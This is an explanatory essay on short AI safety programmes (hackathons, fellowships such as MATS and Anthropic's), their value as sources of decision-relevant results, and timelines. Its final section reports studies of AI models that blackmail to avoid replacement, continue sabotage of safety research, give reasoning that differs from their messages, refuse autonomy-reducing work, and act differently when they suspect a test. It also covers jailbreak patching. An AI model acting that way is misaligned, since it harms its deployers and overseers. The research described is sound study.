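# Research sprints, hackathons and short fellowships as sources of decision-relevant AI safety results

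## How hackathons, sprints and fellowships work

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they fail in unfamiliar conditions, or they pursue goals their makers never intended. Much of it is technical. Researchers test what a model can do or how it behaves (evaluations), look inside models to work out how they reach an answer (interpretability), and design ways to keep a system in check even when its objectives differ from its operators' (control). Governance research deals with laws, institutions and company rules. ERA's *About the Fellowship*, a guide for applicants to a research programme in Cambridge, England, adds technical AI governance, which covers questions such as how a regulator could verify a company's claims about how it develops its models.

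Results from hackathons, sprints and short fellowships could help AI companies decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. They could also help governments decide what to require of those companies, funders decide which projects to pay for, and researchers decide what to work on next.

A good deal of AI safety research now happens in short programmes lasting from a weekend to about four months. Many participants are new to the field, and nearly all must submit or present work at the end. The formats differ mainly in who picks the question and how much time an experienced researcher spends on it.

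### Weekend hackathons

A hackathon, or sprint, is an event of one to three days in which small teams produce a short report or prototype, usually for a panel of judges. Apart Research, which works mostly online, had run 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants by November 2025.

Organisers choose a theme and split it into tracks. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) set out four tracks for an April 2026 event on AI and biological risks, including the screening of DNA orders and the security of desktop machines that print DNA. Each track had a sponsor that also supplied mentors and judges. Teams were to submit a short write-up with any code and data, and a panel of more than 40 judges would score it on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. Prizes totalled $6,000, and the top teams could expect an invitation to a longer fellowship.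 Before releasing submissions, the organisers planned to check them for information that could help an attacker. The scoring criteria did not include whether anybody was waiting for the answer, though a judge could count that under impact.

*Running the Bogota hub* is an organiser's account of one site in a 2026 Apart event, which had 17 physical sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to settle on a question, run whatever experiment would fit, and write a report of four to eight pages. In Bogotá, 33 people turned up on the Friday, and twelve of them were still there at five in the morning after the final evening, finishing their submissions. Most of those who submitted had never done AI safety research, and neither had the organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon.

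Apart Research treats the hackathon weekend as the first of three stages. Promising teams go on to a four-to-six-week "Studio", where they turn their hackathon idea into a research proposal. A smaller number then enter a four-to-six-month fellowship that aims to produce a conference paper. Apart says openly that the weekend is a filter for talent and that most participants are meant to leave after it. Outside organisations can also commission a hackathon on a topic they care about, which gives the event a client that an open call on a broad theme lacks.

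### Part-time team projects

AI Safety Camp runs online for three months, and participants fit the work around their jobs and studies. For its eleventh edition, which ran from January to April 2026, it invited people with some research experience to propose and lead their own projects. A year of doctoral study or an earlier programme of this kind was enough to qualify. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser, and the organisers judged proposals after applicants had revised them in response to feedback. Accepted leads then chose their teams from a second round of applicants.

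Leads had to work at least ten hours a week. AI Safety Camp asked the same of team members in its 2023 edition, including a weekly meeting. Over three months, that is roughly 130 hours a person, or a little more than three weeks of full-time work.

The projects vary widely. AI Safety Camp's list for its eleventh edition includes a simulation of a market in permits for large AI training runs, a test of whether AI agents collude in market games, and a YouTube channel on the dangers of losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers. The permit project was meant to produce a checklist for regulators, so it was at least aimed at people who might have a decision to make. The lead of another project, who wanted to map the assumptions behind predictions of human extinction, expected to produce one or more posts on the forum LessWrong.

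### Mentored fellowships

A fellowship is a funded, usually full-time research placement under a mentor, an experienced researcher who proposes or shapes the project and supervises it. The best-known example is MATS, which groups fellows into "streams", each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Its *Summer 2026* programme offered 120 places and 100 mentors in Berkeley and London, for ten to twelve weeks.

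How MATS fellows get their research questions depends on the stream. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In another, on the theory of agents, mentor and fellow discuss the options and try to settle on a topic by the second week. The megastream, which pools many mentors, opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some of them and then submit their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at its milestones.

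After that the fellow does most of the work alone or with a few peers. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Over twelve weeks, that minimum adds up to about twelve hours of the mentor's time, compared with 480 of the fellow's. MATS also has research managers on staff who track progress and help when a project stalls. Fellows complete a research plan about midway through the program and present a poster at a closing symposium.

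Fellows can work for much longer than a programme's stated length. MATS reports that about 75% of its fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, and estimates that extensions account for about 60% of all the time people spend in the programme. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-week programme in London with up to six months of further funding for strong projects. About 90% of recent applicants for that extension received it. A paper from a "twelve-week" fellowship may therefore rest on nine months of work or more, which matters when judging what a short programme can do.

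Policy fellowships tend to leave the research question more open. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* brings fellows to the Centre for the Governance of AI in London for three months. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then agree on a proposal with a supervisor. They may produce a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. ERA's ten-week fellowship takes both technical and policy projects. ERA develops project ideas with fellows and matches them with mentors only after making its final offers. Pivotal has a cohort of about 25 fellows, who usually produce a paper or a policy brief.

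Two programmes depart from this pattern in ways that bear on decisions. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* takes projects other than traditional research, pitched by GovAI or a partner organisation. In summer 2026 one partner was the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, so some fellows could work on something a government office had asked for. The organisers of LASR Labs describe their programme as built for research output, a description few of the other organisers would give of theirs. Fellows work in supervised teams of three or four, and each team has 13 weeks to take one research question through to a submitted paper.

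### A fellowship run by an AI company

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship on its own research priorities. It started the program in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since reported a total of more than 200 fellows. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public output, such as a paper.

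Fellows are not Anthropic employees and do not work in its offices. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered shared workspaces in Berkeley and London that mentors visit, a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows were to work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces, which restricts projects to questions they can answer without the company's private systems. But because mentors work for a company that decides how to train and release models, a useful finding can reach those decision-makers more directly than one from an independent team.

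### Scale and timing

In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, counted around 20 research fellowships and expected them to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They estimated that a few thousand researchers already worked in the field. The yearly intake is therefore similar in scale to the existing workforce, but the number of distinct people must be somewhat lower, because entrants commonly go through several programmes in turn.

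Fellowships turn down most applicants. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, a rate of about 5%. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants.

Scheduling is a less obvious constraint, because most programmes run once or twice a year and take applications only in a short window (cleverhack, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, 2026). GovAI closed applications for its winter 2027 fellowship on 12 July 2026, and the fellows finish on 9 April 2027, almost nine months later. A question that comes up in August and needs an answer by Christmas does not fit that schedule. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, which shortens the wait a little. Hackathons are much quicker to set up, and Apart says it can launch a programme on a new subject within weeks.

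### Results and trained people

All these programmes can produce both research results and people who are able to do research. The central question is whether the results have settled technical or strategic questions that somebody had to decide, or whether the programmes have mostly served to find and train researchers.

Most of the organisers describe developing people as their main aim. MATS says it aims to solve a talent bottleneck, AI Safety Camp calls itself "primarily a learning-by-doing training program", and ERA uses the phrase "talent-first". Anthropic names both talent development and research output as aims, and reports that more than 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and more than 35% later joined the company full-time. These statements come from pages meant to attract applicants or donors, and are evidence only of intention. A company may still act on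 a finding from a training programme, and papers from a programme designed for output may go unused. Häberli and colleagues report that fellows rate Pivotal's quality at 8.8 out of 10, but warn that satisfaction is not the same as research impact.

The two products can also call for different kinds of project. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg reviews the public project lists of four programmes (MATS, Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and SPAR), compares each project to a bet, and reads the lists as a sign of where the field wants to train its next researchers. A good training project is one a newcomer can finish in ten weeks and show to an employer. The question a regulator most needs answered may be too large or too dull for that, or may depend on data that no fellow can get.

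The value of the training depends on what the field lacks. Kairos and Constellation argue that each additional researcher now brings smaller returns, especially outside the top tenth, and that the field has more good ideas ready to use than people able to implement them. They wrote this while announcing a programme for non-researchers, which gave them a reason to hold that view. But if they are even partly right, a fellowship is harder to justify by its alumni's careers alone, and it matters more whether anyone uses its results.

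### Decision-relevant results and levels of uptake

A result is decision-relevant if it could change what an identifiable person or body does, and if it arrives before they must choose. A council committee that votes in March is an identifiable body, but "policymakers" are not, and a finding that reaches the committee in April is too late for that vote. Relevance is judged before the result is known, so a study that confirms the committee's plan still qualifies if a different result would have led the committee to drop it.

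Once a result exists, it helps to distinguish four levels of uptake. Suppose a student measures how far cars skid in the rain on the road outside a primary school.

1. Published: the student puts the thesis online, and nobody does anything further with it.
2. Built on by other researchers: a student in another town borrows the method and extends it to snow. The road outside the school stays as it was.
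3. Used in practice: the council's engineers adopt the method for their yearly inspections, but they go on repairing the same roads in the same order.
4. Shown to have changed a decision: the council had set money aside for a speed camera. After reading the thesis it pays for a new road surface instead, and the minutes of the meeting give the thesis as the reason.

A result need not reach these levels in order. A private memo can change a decision without reaching the first level, and hundreds of researchers can build on a paper that changes no decision outside their field. A decision-relevant result can also stop at the first level if the council never hears of the thesis. The fourth level is the hardest to establish because this requires a record of what the council intended to do before it read the thesis, and few organisations keep such records or make them public. The thesis may have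 influenced the vote even if no such record exists.

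## When a short study is worth running

The council in that example could have asked how much the skid measurements would be worth to it before the student made any. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has had a method for answering such questions since the 1960s. The same method works for a company deciding whether to wait for a fellow's ten-week project, or whether to sponsor a weekend hackathon.

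### The value-of-information formula

*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) describes a construction company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and no bidder sees the other bids. Howard asked how much the company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid. If it knew that bid, it would bid just below it when this left a profit, and otherwise not bid. The information is worth the company's expected profit when it bids this way, minus its expected profit when it bids without the information.

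Real studies seldom give certainty. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), had already worked on the economics of sampling, where a study narrows the uncertainty and leaves some of it in place. *Welfare Analysis Meets Study Design*, an online tutorial, traces two measures back to their book. The expected value of perfect information shows whether a question is worth any research at all, and the expected value of sample information helps in designing a particular study. Both come from one formula:

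> value of information = E over y [ max over a of E(U | a, y) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

Here *a* is an action open to the decision-maker, *y* is a result the study might produce, and *U* is the value of the outcome. *E* means expected value, the average over everything still unknown, weighted by probability. The term after the minus sign is the expected value of the best action given what the decision-maker already believes. The term before it is the expected value if the decision-maker sees the result, revises the probabilities and then picks the action that looks best. It is averaged over the possible results because nobody knows beforehand which one the study will produce.

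*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives an example. An investor can buy a bond worth 1 or a stock that is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so the investor buys the bond. An investor who could learn the stock's value first would buy the stock if it was worth 3 and the bond otherwise, for an average of 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1, or 4/3.

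If every possible result would lead to the same action, the study is worth nothing, however interesting it is. A study cannot have negative expected value for a single decision-maker who gets it free and interprets it correctly. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) gives a proof. The decision-maker could ignore the result and keep the original choice. Because the revised probabilities average out to the original ones, this policy has the same expected value as acting without the study. Choosing the best action for each result is at least as good.

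### A safeguard that may not work

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to build a monitor, a second AI model that watches a coding agent and flags suspicious actions. The monitor costs $2 million to build and is worth $5 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that it works (the "prior"). These numbers are illustrative.

Without a study, building has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5 and not building has a value of 0, so the company does not build. A perfect study has a 30% chance of showing that the monitor works, in which case the company would build it and gain 3. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is the most the company should pay for any study of this question.

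Suppose a ten-week study detects a working monitor 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 10% of the time. The result is positive in 31% of cases: 24% where the monitor works (0.3 × 0.8) and 7% where it does not (0.7 × 0.1). After a positive result, the chance that the monitor works is 24/31, or 77%, and building has an expected value of 1.87. After a negative result, the chance falls to 9% and the company does not build. The study is worth 0.31 × 1.87, or 0.58.

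A weekend study is less reliable. Suppose it passes a working monitor 60% of the time and a useless one 40% of the time.

| Study | Chance of a positive result | Chance the monitor works after a positive result | Value of building after a positive result | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Ten weeks | 31% | 77% | 1.87 | 0.58 |
| Weekend | 46% | 39% | −0.04 | 0 |

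A positive result from the weekend study raises the monitor's chance of working from 30% to 39%. But building it is worthwhile only above 40%, so the company would not build it whatever the study found.

The weekend study's value of exactly zero depends on the numbers. With a prior of 31%, it would be worth 0.006, still almost nothing. With a prior of 40%, where the company is indifferent about building, it would be worth 0.24. Studies are most useful to people who are close to changing their minds. A company already 90% sure of the monitor would build it even after a negative result from the ten-week study, so the longer study would be worth nothing to it either.

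*The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the usual rule that data are worth obtaining only if their expected value exceeds their cost. Ten weeks of stipend and computing cost about $73,000 at the rates Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows in the United States, excluding mentors' time and office space. In this example, the study would be worth $580,000 to the company.

### Reaching the decision-maker in time

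The company gains the $580,000 only if it sees the result before it decides and then acts on it, so the study is worth $580,000 times the chance that both happen. If the result has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and the company has a 40% chance of acting on it when it does, the combined chance is 20% and the study is worth about $116,000. If the combined chance falls below about 13%, the study is worth less than its $73,000 cost.

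A worse study can be the better choice if it is more likely to arrive in time. A perfect study with a 50% chance of arriving in time is worth 0.45, while the ten-week study, with an 80% chance, is worth 0.46.

A company can also put off its decision until the study is done, but waiting makes a working monitor less valuable. If its value fell from 5 to 4, the ten-week study would be worth 0.34.

### Where the formula needs care

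The example has one decision-maker with one clear choice, but published research can have many readers. If three companies face the same choice and each has a 20% chance of using the study, its total value is about 0.35. Adding values this way doesn't work when one decision settles another, for instance if a regulator makes the monitor compulsory and the companies have nothing left to decide.

Readers can also value the same study differently. A regulator who counted harm to the public might value a working monitor at 8 and would then require it by default. A negative result from the weekend study would change that decision, so the study is worth 0.12 to the regulator, even though it is worth nothing to the company. Both would still prefer the ten-week study if it were free and on time. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one study is at least as good as another for every decision-maker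 exactly when adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. The ten-week study meets this condition relative to the weekend study.

Information can do harm when interests conflict. In Howard's auction, the company's discovery hurts the rival who would otherwise have won the contract. A paper on how to get around a monitor helps both the monitor's builders and anyone who wants to evade it, and its net value depends on who acts first.

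A study's value is harder to estimate when the decision it would inform is vague. Much governance research concerns questions such as how governments should treat models that anyone can download, where nobody has yet listed the options. When the choice is concrete, an analyst can estimate the probability that it will arise. If there is a 10% chance that some company will face the monitor decision while the result is still valid, the study is worth at most 0.058. But almost any paper could inform some imaginable decision, so such an estimate deserves little trust unless somebody can say who would choose, what the options are, and which result would change the choice.

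Exploratory work can meet that standard, even though people do it before they know what the options are, because it often informs an immediate decision about what to study next. Suppose the ten-week study costs 0.5, so that running it straight away has a net value of 0.08. If the company runs the weekend study first, and continues to the longer one only after a positive result, the net value rises to about 0.15. The weekend study therefore adds about 0.07, although it could never have justified building the monitor by itself. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a hackathon that feeds into a longer fellowship, as Apart Research's does, but it applies only if somebody uses the weekend results to choose the fellowship projects.

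Two weekend studies can also have value as a pair even if neither has any alone. If both come out positive, the chance that the monitor works rises to 49%, and the pair is worth 0.10. Both calculations assume that the studies make independent errors, but two teams that use the same flawed test on the same model will tend to make the same errors.

The ten-week study can also mislead. In 7% of cases it leads the company to build a useless monitor and lose 2, in 24% it leads the company to build a working one and gain 3, and in the remaining 69% the company does what it would have done anyway. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* separates a study's actual value from its expected value, and here the two nearly always differ. A study that changed nothing, or even made matters worse, may still have been a good bet. This makes it harder to judge fellowships by their traced effects, because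 even if every fellow produced a study as good as this one and every company read it, more than two-thirds of the projects would have changed no decision.

The guarantee against negative expected value also fails if the reader misjudges how reliable a study is. A company that acted on every positive weekend result would lose 0.02 on average. If eagerness for a positive result pushed the false-positive rate from 40% to 60%, the average loss would be 0.30. Selective reporting adds to the problem, because when ten teams independently run the weekend test on a useless monitor, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If the organisers publicise only the most exciting finding, readers learn almost nothing about the monitor from it.

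### What it costs to gain a researcher

A programme whose results nobody uses may still be worth its cost for the people it trains. A simple model of that second product is:

> researcher-years gained = participants × conversion rate × (years in which research still matters − years of ramp-up)

The conversion rate is the share of participants who become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have done so. Ramp-up is the time a newcomer needs before doing useful work. An example programme has 100 participants, a budget of $300,000, one year of ramp-up and a conversion rate of 5 to 10%. The range for the conversion rate comes from surveys of former participants.

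| Years in which research still matters | Researcher-years gained | Cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no gain at any price |
| 2 | 5–10 | $30,000–$60,000 |
| 5 | 20–40 | $7,500–$15,000 |
| 10 | 45–90 | $3,300–$6,700 |
| 13 | 60–120 | $2,500–$5,000 |

A budget of $3,000 per participant fits a part-time online programme. For a full-time fellowship at $73,000 per participant, with the same conversion rates, a researcher-year would cost about $730,000 to $1.5 million with two years left, and $81,000 to $162,000 with ten. The fellowship's conversion rates could well be higher, because fellows get more training, or lower, because a programme that admits one applicant in twenty may mostly pick people who were already heading for the field.

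The model leaves out salaries, which are paid during the ramp-up as well as after it. At about $200,000 a year, roughly Anthropic's stipend annualised, a new researcher with two years left costs $400,000 in pay for one productive year. With ten years left, the figure is about $222,000 per productive year. So for the cheap programme, the longer horizon cuts the full cost of a productive researcher-year roughly in half, while the training cost alone falls ninefold. The model also weights all researcher-years equally, though researchers differ in ability and some work on questions that matter little.

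### How AI timelines shift the balance

The number of years left depends largely on when AI systems take over the research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down a great deal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

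Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, as Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up AI research enough to sustain a runaway feedback loop without much more computing power or real-world data. Erdil put the chance of this at 10 to 20% over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

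The value of a programme that starts in January 2027 depends heavily on which of the two views is right. If human research stops mattering at the end of 2027, a newcomer who needs a year to become productive contributes nothing. If human research matters until 2040, the same programme adds 60 to 120 researcher-years at $2,500 to $5,000 each.

Using a single date is misleading, however, because most of the researcher-years come from scenarios where automation arrives late. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and otherwise mentions 2028 or 2029. Putting a 50% chance on the end of 2027 and 25% each on the ends of 2028 and 2029 gives a cost of $40,000 to $80,000 per researcher-year. Someone who shared that view but gave 2040 a 10% chance would get $16,000 to $32,000. A rough version of Erdil's view, with a 20% chance of two years and an 80%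 chance of thirteen, gives about $3,100 to $6,100. Training therefore looks much worse on Kokotajlo's view, but a little doubt about that view removes much of the difference.

Even if the AI Futures Project is right, training could be worth more than these sums suggest, for two reasons. The project's milestone compares AI working alone with people working without AI, so human researchers could still contribute after AI reaches it. Lifland and colleagues also want AI companies to pause or slow down, and a pause or slowdown would give newcomers more time to become useful.

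A study can be useful as soon as it is finished, before its participants have built careers in the field. A ten-week project that begins in January 2027 ends in March, so a company can use it for a decision in April whichever forecast is right. Suppose the 100 participants form 25 teams, and each team has a one-in-fifty chance of producing a study that is as good as the ten-week one and that a company uses. At the stakes in the example, the expected value of their results is about $290,000, nearly the programme's whole budget. These results are the only return if one year is left, but with thirteen years left the programme also produces its 60 to 120 researcher-years.

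Short timelines favour only results that inform a decision a few months away. A study meant for a decision in 2030 loses most of its value if AI can redo it better in 2028, and exploratory work loses value in the same way because its benefits come later.

The forecasts change faster than most programmes can plan. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. The sharp revision to 2027 came less than three months later. Its main cause was an estimate of how fast Anthropic is now progressing, made by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress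 by a factor of 1.7. Under even its most aggressive August forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. Erdil's forecast seems to have moved too, since an earlier interview by Patel has a segment titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". GovAI has to choose its winter fellows months before they finish their work, without knowing which forecast will look right by then.

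## Technical results from mentored fellowships and what was done with them

Anthropic's account of its fellows' work includes five results whose use after publication outsiders can partly trace. Anthropic adopted one of them, a method for blocking new jailbreaks, for its own models. Both Anthropic and the British government test models with another, an auditing tool called Petri. Other researchers have built on a study of blackmail by AI agents and on the discovery of "subliminal learning". There is least evidence of later use for the fifth result, a set of tools that show some of a model's internal steps. There is no public record of what a company or government would have done without any one of these results, so none clearly reaches the fourth level of uptake, though the jailbreak defence comes closest.

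### Patching jailbreaks quickly

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that an AI model gives help it would normally refuse. Attackers have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked in *Rapid Response* whether a company could manage without a perfect defence by patching each new attack soon after it appeared.

The approach starts from one or a few observed attacks. A language model writes many variations on each, and the company uses these to build a defence against the whole family. The researchers compared five ways of building such a defence, on three models and against six families of attack. They also checked whether each defence stopped altered attacks that had not been used to build it, and whether it made the system refuse harmless requests.

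The best method used the variations to retrain a filter that screens users' messages. With one example from each family, it reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% on average, so about four attacks succeeded for every thousand that had succeeded before. For altered attacks, the reduction was 93.6%, which left about 64 per thousand. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

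The experiment assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues point out that the method's practical value depends on fast detection and on the kind of misuse the company fears. A patch that arrives a week later can't stop someone who needed only one answer and already has it, but it can interrupt a project that needs months of help.

Anthropic was worried about long projects of that kind. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that most of the ways a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve repeated help over a long period. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic has committed to applying once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. One part protects the model from theft, and the other makes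 the released model hard to misuse. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could not rule this out.

The rules for releasing a model under ASL-3 require "rapid remediation", which means fixing holes in the defences soon after they are found. Anthropic lists one measure under that requirement, jailbreak rapid response, and cites the paper by Peng and colleagues. It calls the research "an important part of why we believe rapid remediation is feasible". Anthropic's main protection is a set of classifiers that read messages and replies as they pass and block dangerous content. It planned to use rapid response to repair those classifiers within days or weeks of a new jailbreak. The phrase "key component" on Anthropic's recruitment page therefore fairly describes the research's role in rapid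 remediation but somewhat overstates its role in ASL-3 as a whole.

It is harder to tell whether the paper changed a decision. It came out in November 2024, six months before the release of Opus 4, and helped Anthropic meet one of its own written requirements. But Anthropic does not say what it would have done if the experiment had failed. It might have found another way to patch jailbreaks, or held Opus 4 back. It might also have released the model under its older, weaker protections, since it had not concluded that ASL-3 was necessary. Anthropic also had not yet measured how quickly it could patch real attacks, which it planned to do with reports from its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

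According to a footnote in the paper, the work started during MATS, so the method is properly a MATS result. Anthropic attributes it to "an Anthropic fellow", but the first cohort of its fellowship was not due to start until March 2025, four months after the paper appeared. Alwin Peng, the first author, had joined Anthropic by the time of publication. He and Nicholas Carlini later mentored two fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, who built AI agents that search for flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents identified flaws worth $4.6 million and, separately, found two that nobody had known about.

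### Petri, an automated auditor

Testing how a model behaves usually means inventing a situation, writing the emails and files that go with it, running the model and reading the transcripts. With Petri, other AI models do most of this work. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An "auditor" model then plays the user and makes up the responses of any software the tested model tries to use. If the tested model refuses or responds with suspicion, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A "judge" model then scores the conversation for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

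Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Several models, playing agents inside fictional companies, tried to report their employers for wrongdoing. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The best-documented outside user is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, which tested Sonnet 4.5 with a pre-release version of Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of tests that AISI built on Petri. AISI used them to check whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research,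 for example by doing a poor job of a task meant to change how a future model behaves.

AISI tested GPT-5 and three Claude models and found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some sessions, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly, especially research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of not being caught.

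AISI then ran a second round on four newer Claude models. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, again found no model that began sabotage unprompted. They also added a harder test, in which the model took over a session where earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. In most of the Mythos Preview cases, the model's private reasoning did not match what it told the user, which is relevant to deciding how closely to supervise it.

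Researchers elsewhere have examined Petri itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used it to compare ordinary models with copies whose safety training had been removed. Petri's "concerning" score separated the two almost perfectly. However, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the results can depend on the auditor's background material.

Petri is better at ranking models than at measuring how dangerous any one of them is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour, and that this mix is largely arbitrary. A company can reasonably use Petri to check whether a new model deceives users more than the last one did. A rule such as "do not release above 0.2" would make little sense unless the company also fixed the scenarios and the judge.

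Anthropic also had an obvious conflict of interest, since it was testing its own products with its own tool. In May 2026, it transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tests for AI models (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, which ran the sabotage tests.

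This evidence puts Petri firmly at the third level, use in practice. The fourth level requires an example of a release delayed or a safeguard added because of a Petri result, and Anthropic's announcements of the tool's three versions contain none. Most of AISI's findings were reassuring, and an outsider cannot tell whether bad ones would have changed anyone's decision.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

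When Anthropic introduced Petri, it gave the example of investigating whether models would use blackmail to preserve their goals. Another fellowship project had studied this directly. According to Anthropic, the fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. In some versions the model faced replacement, and in others its goals conflicted with the company's. Models from several developers responded with harmful actions, including blackmail. This behaviour is called "agentic misalignment", meaning that an AI agent works against the organisation that deployed it.

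A team at Google DeepMind used the test to study its own company's model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines a version of Gemini whose only training after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, often written by another model, the "teacher". This version of Gemini blackmailed people in the simulated office, and other models did not.

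Engels and Nanda identified small sets of training prompts that seemed to matter for the blackmail behaviour. Deleting these prompts did not remove the behaviour, but keeping them and having a different teacher model write the answers did. They concluded that much of the blackmail behaviour had passed from the teacher to the student in ways that filtering does not catch. This finding is useful to anyone who trains models, but only Google could show whether it has changed how it trains Gemini as a result.

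Engels and Nanda themselves call the blackmail scenario "highly contrived", the usual objection to such research. A model that learns it will be replaced and finds compromising emails the same afternoon may just be continuing a story whose next step is obvious. The reports about clean water in the ocean support this explanation, and Anthropic suggested that models there might be following "narrative patterns more than … a coherent drive to minimize harm". If so, the blackmail rate in the test is a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail a real employer.

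Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In AISI's first study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

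Souly and colleagues separate two sources of models' suspicion that they are being tested. One is the environment, such as a user who writes strangely or a software tool that returns implausible files, and better engineering can remove it. AISI rebuilt Petri's simulated workplace to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran ordinary tasks through it. When models had to pick which of two sessions came from a test, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time.

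The rest of the suspicion comes from the task. Few people ask a model to retrain its own successor, so the request itself suggests a test, however realistic the office looks. Even in AISI's improved version, models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate a test if the real task would look just as suspicious, because the model would then have the same doubts when deployed. This seems right for a model that helps with safety research inside an AI company. The argument is weaker for the simulated office, where the suspicious part is a convenient coincidence.

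One experiment bears directly on the objection. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to be more realistic and added a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Misbehaviour should then have fallen if models misbehaved mainly because the tests looked fake, or risen if awareness had been suppressing it. For most of the ten models it stayed roughly the same. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some had probably overlooked temptations that were now harder to spot. The result offers some reassurance about Petri's scenarios in general, but the experiment did not test the blackmail study, and about half of the awareness remained.

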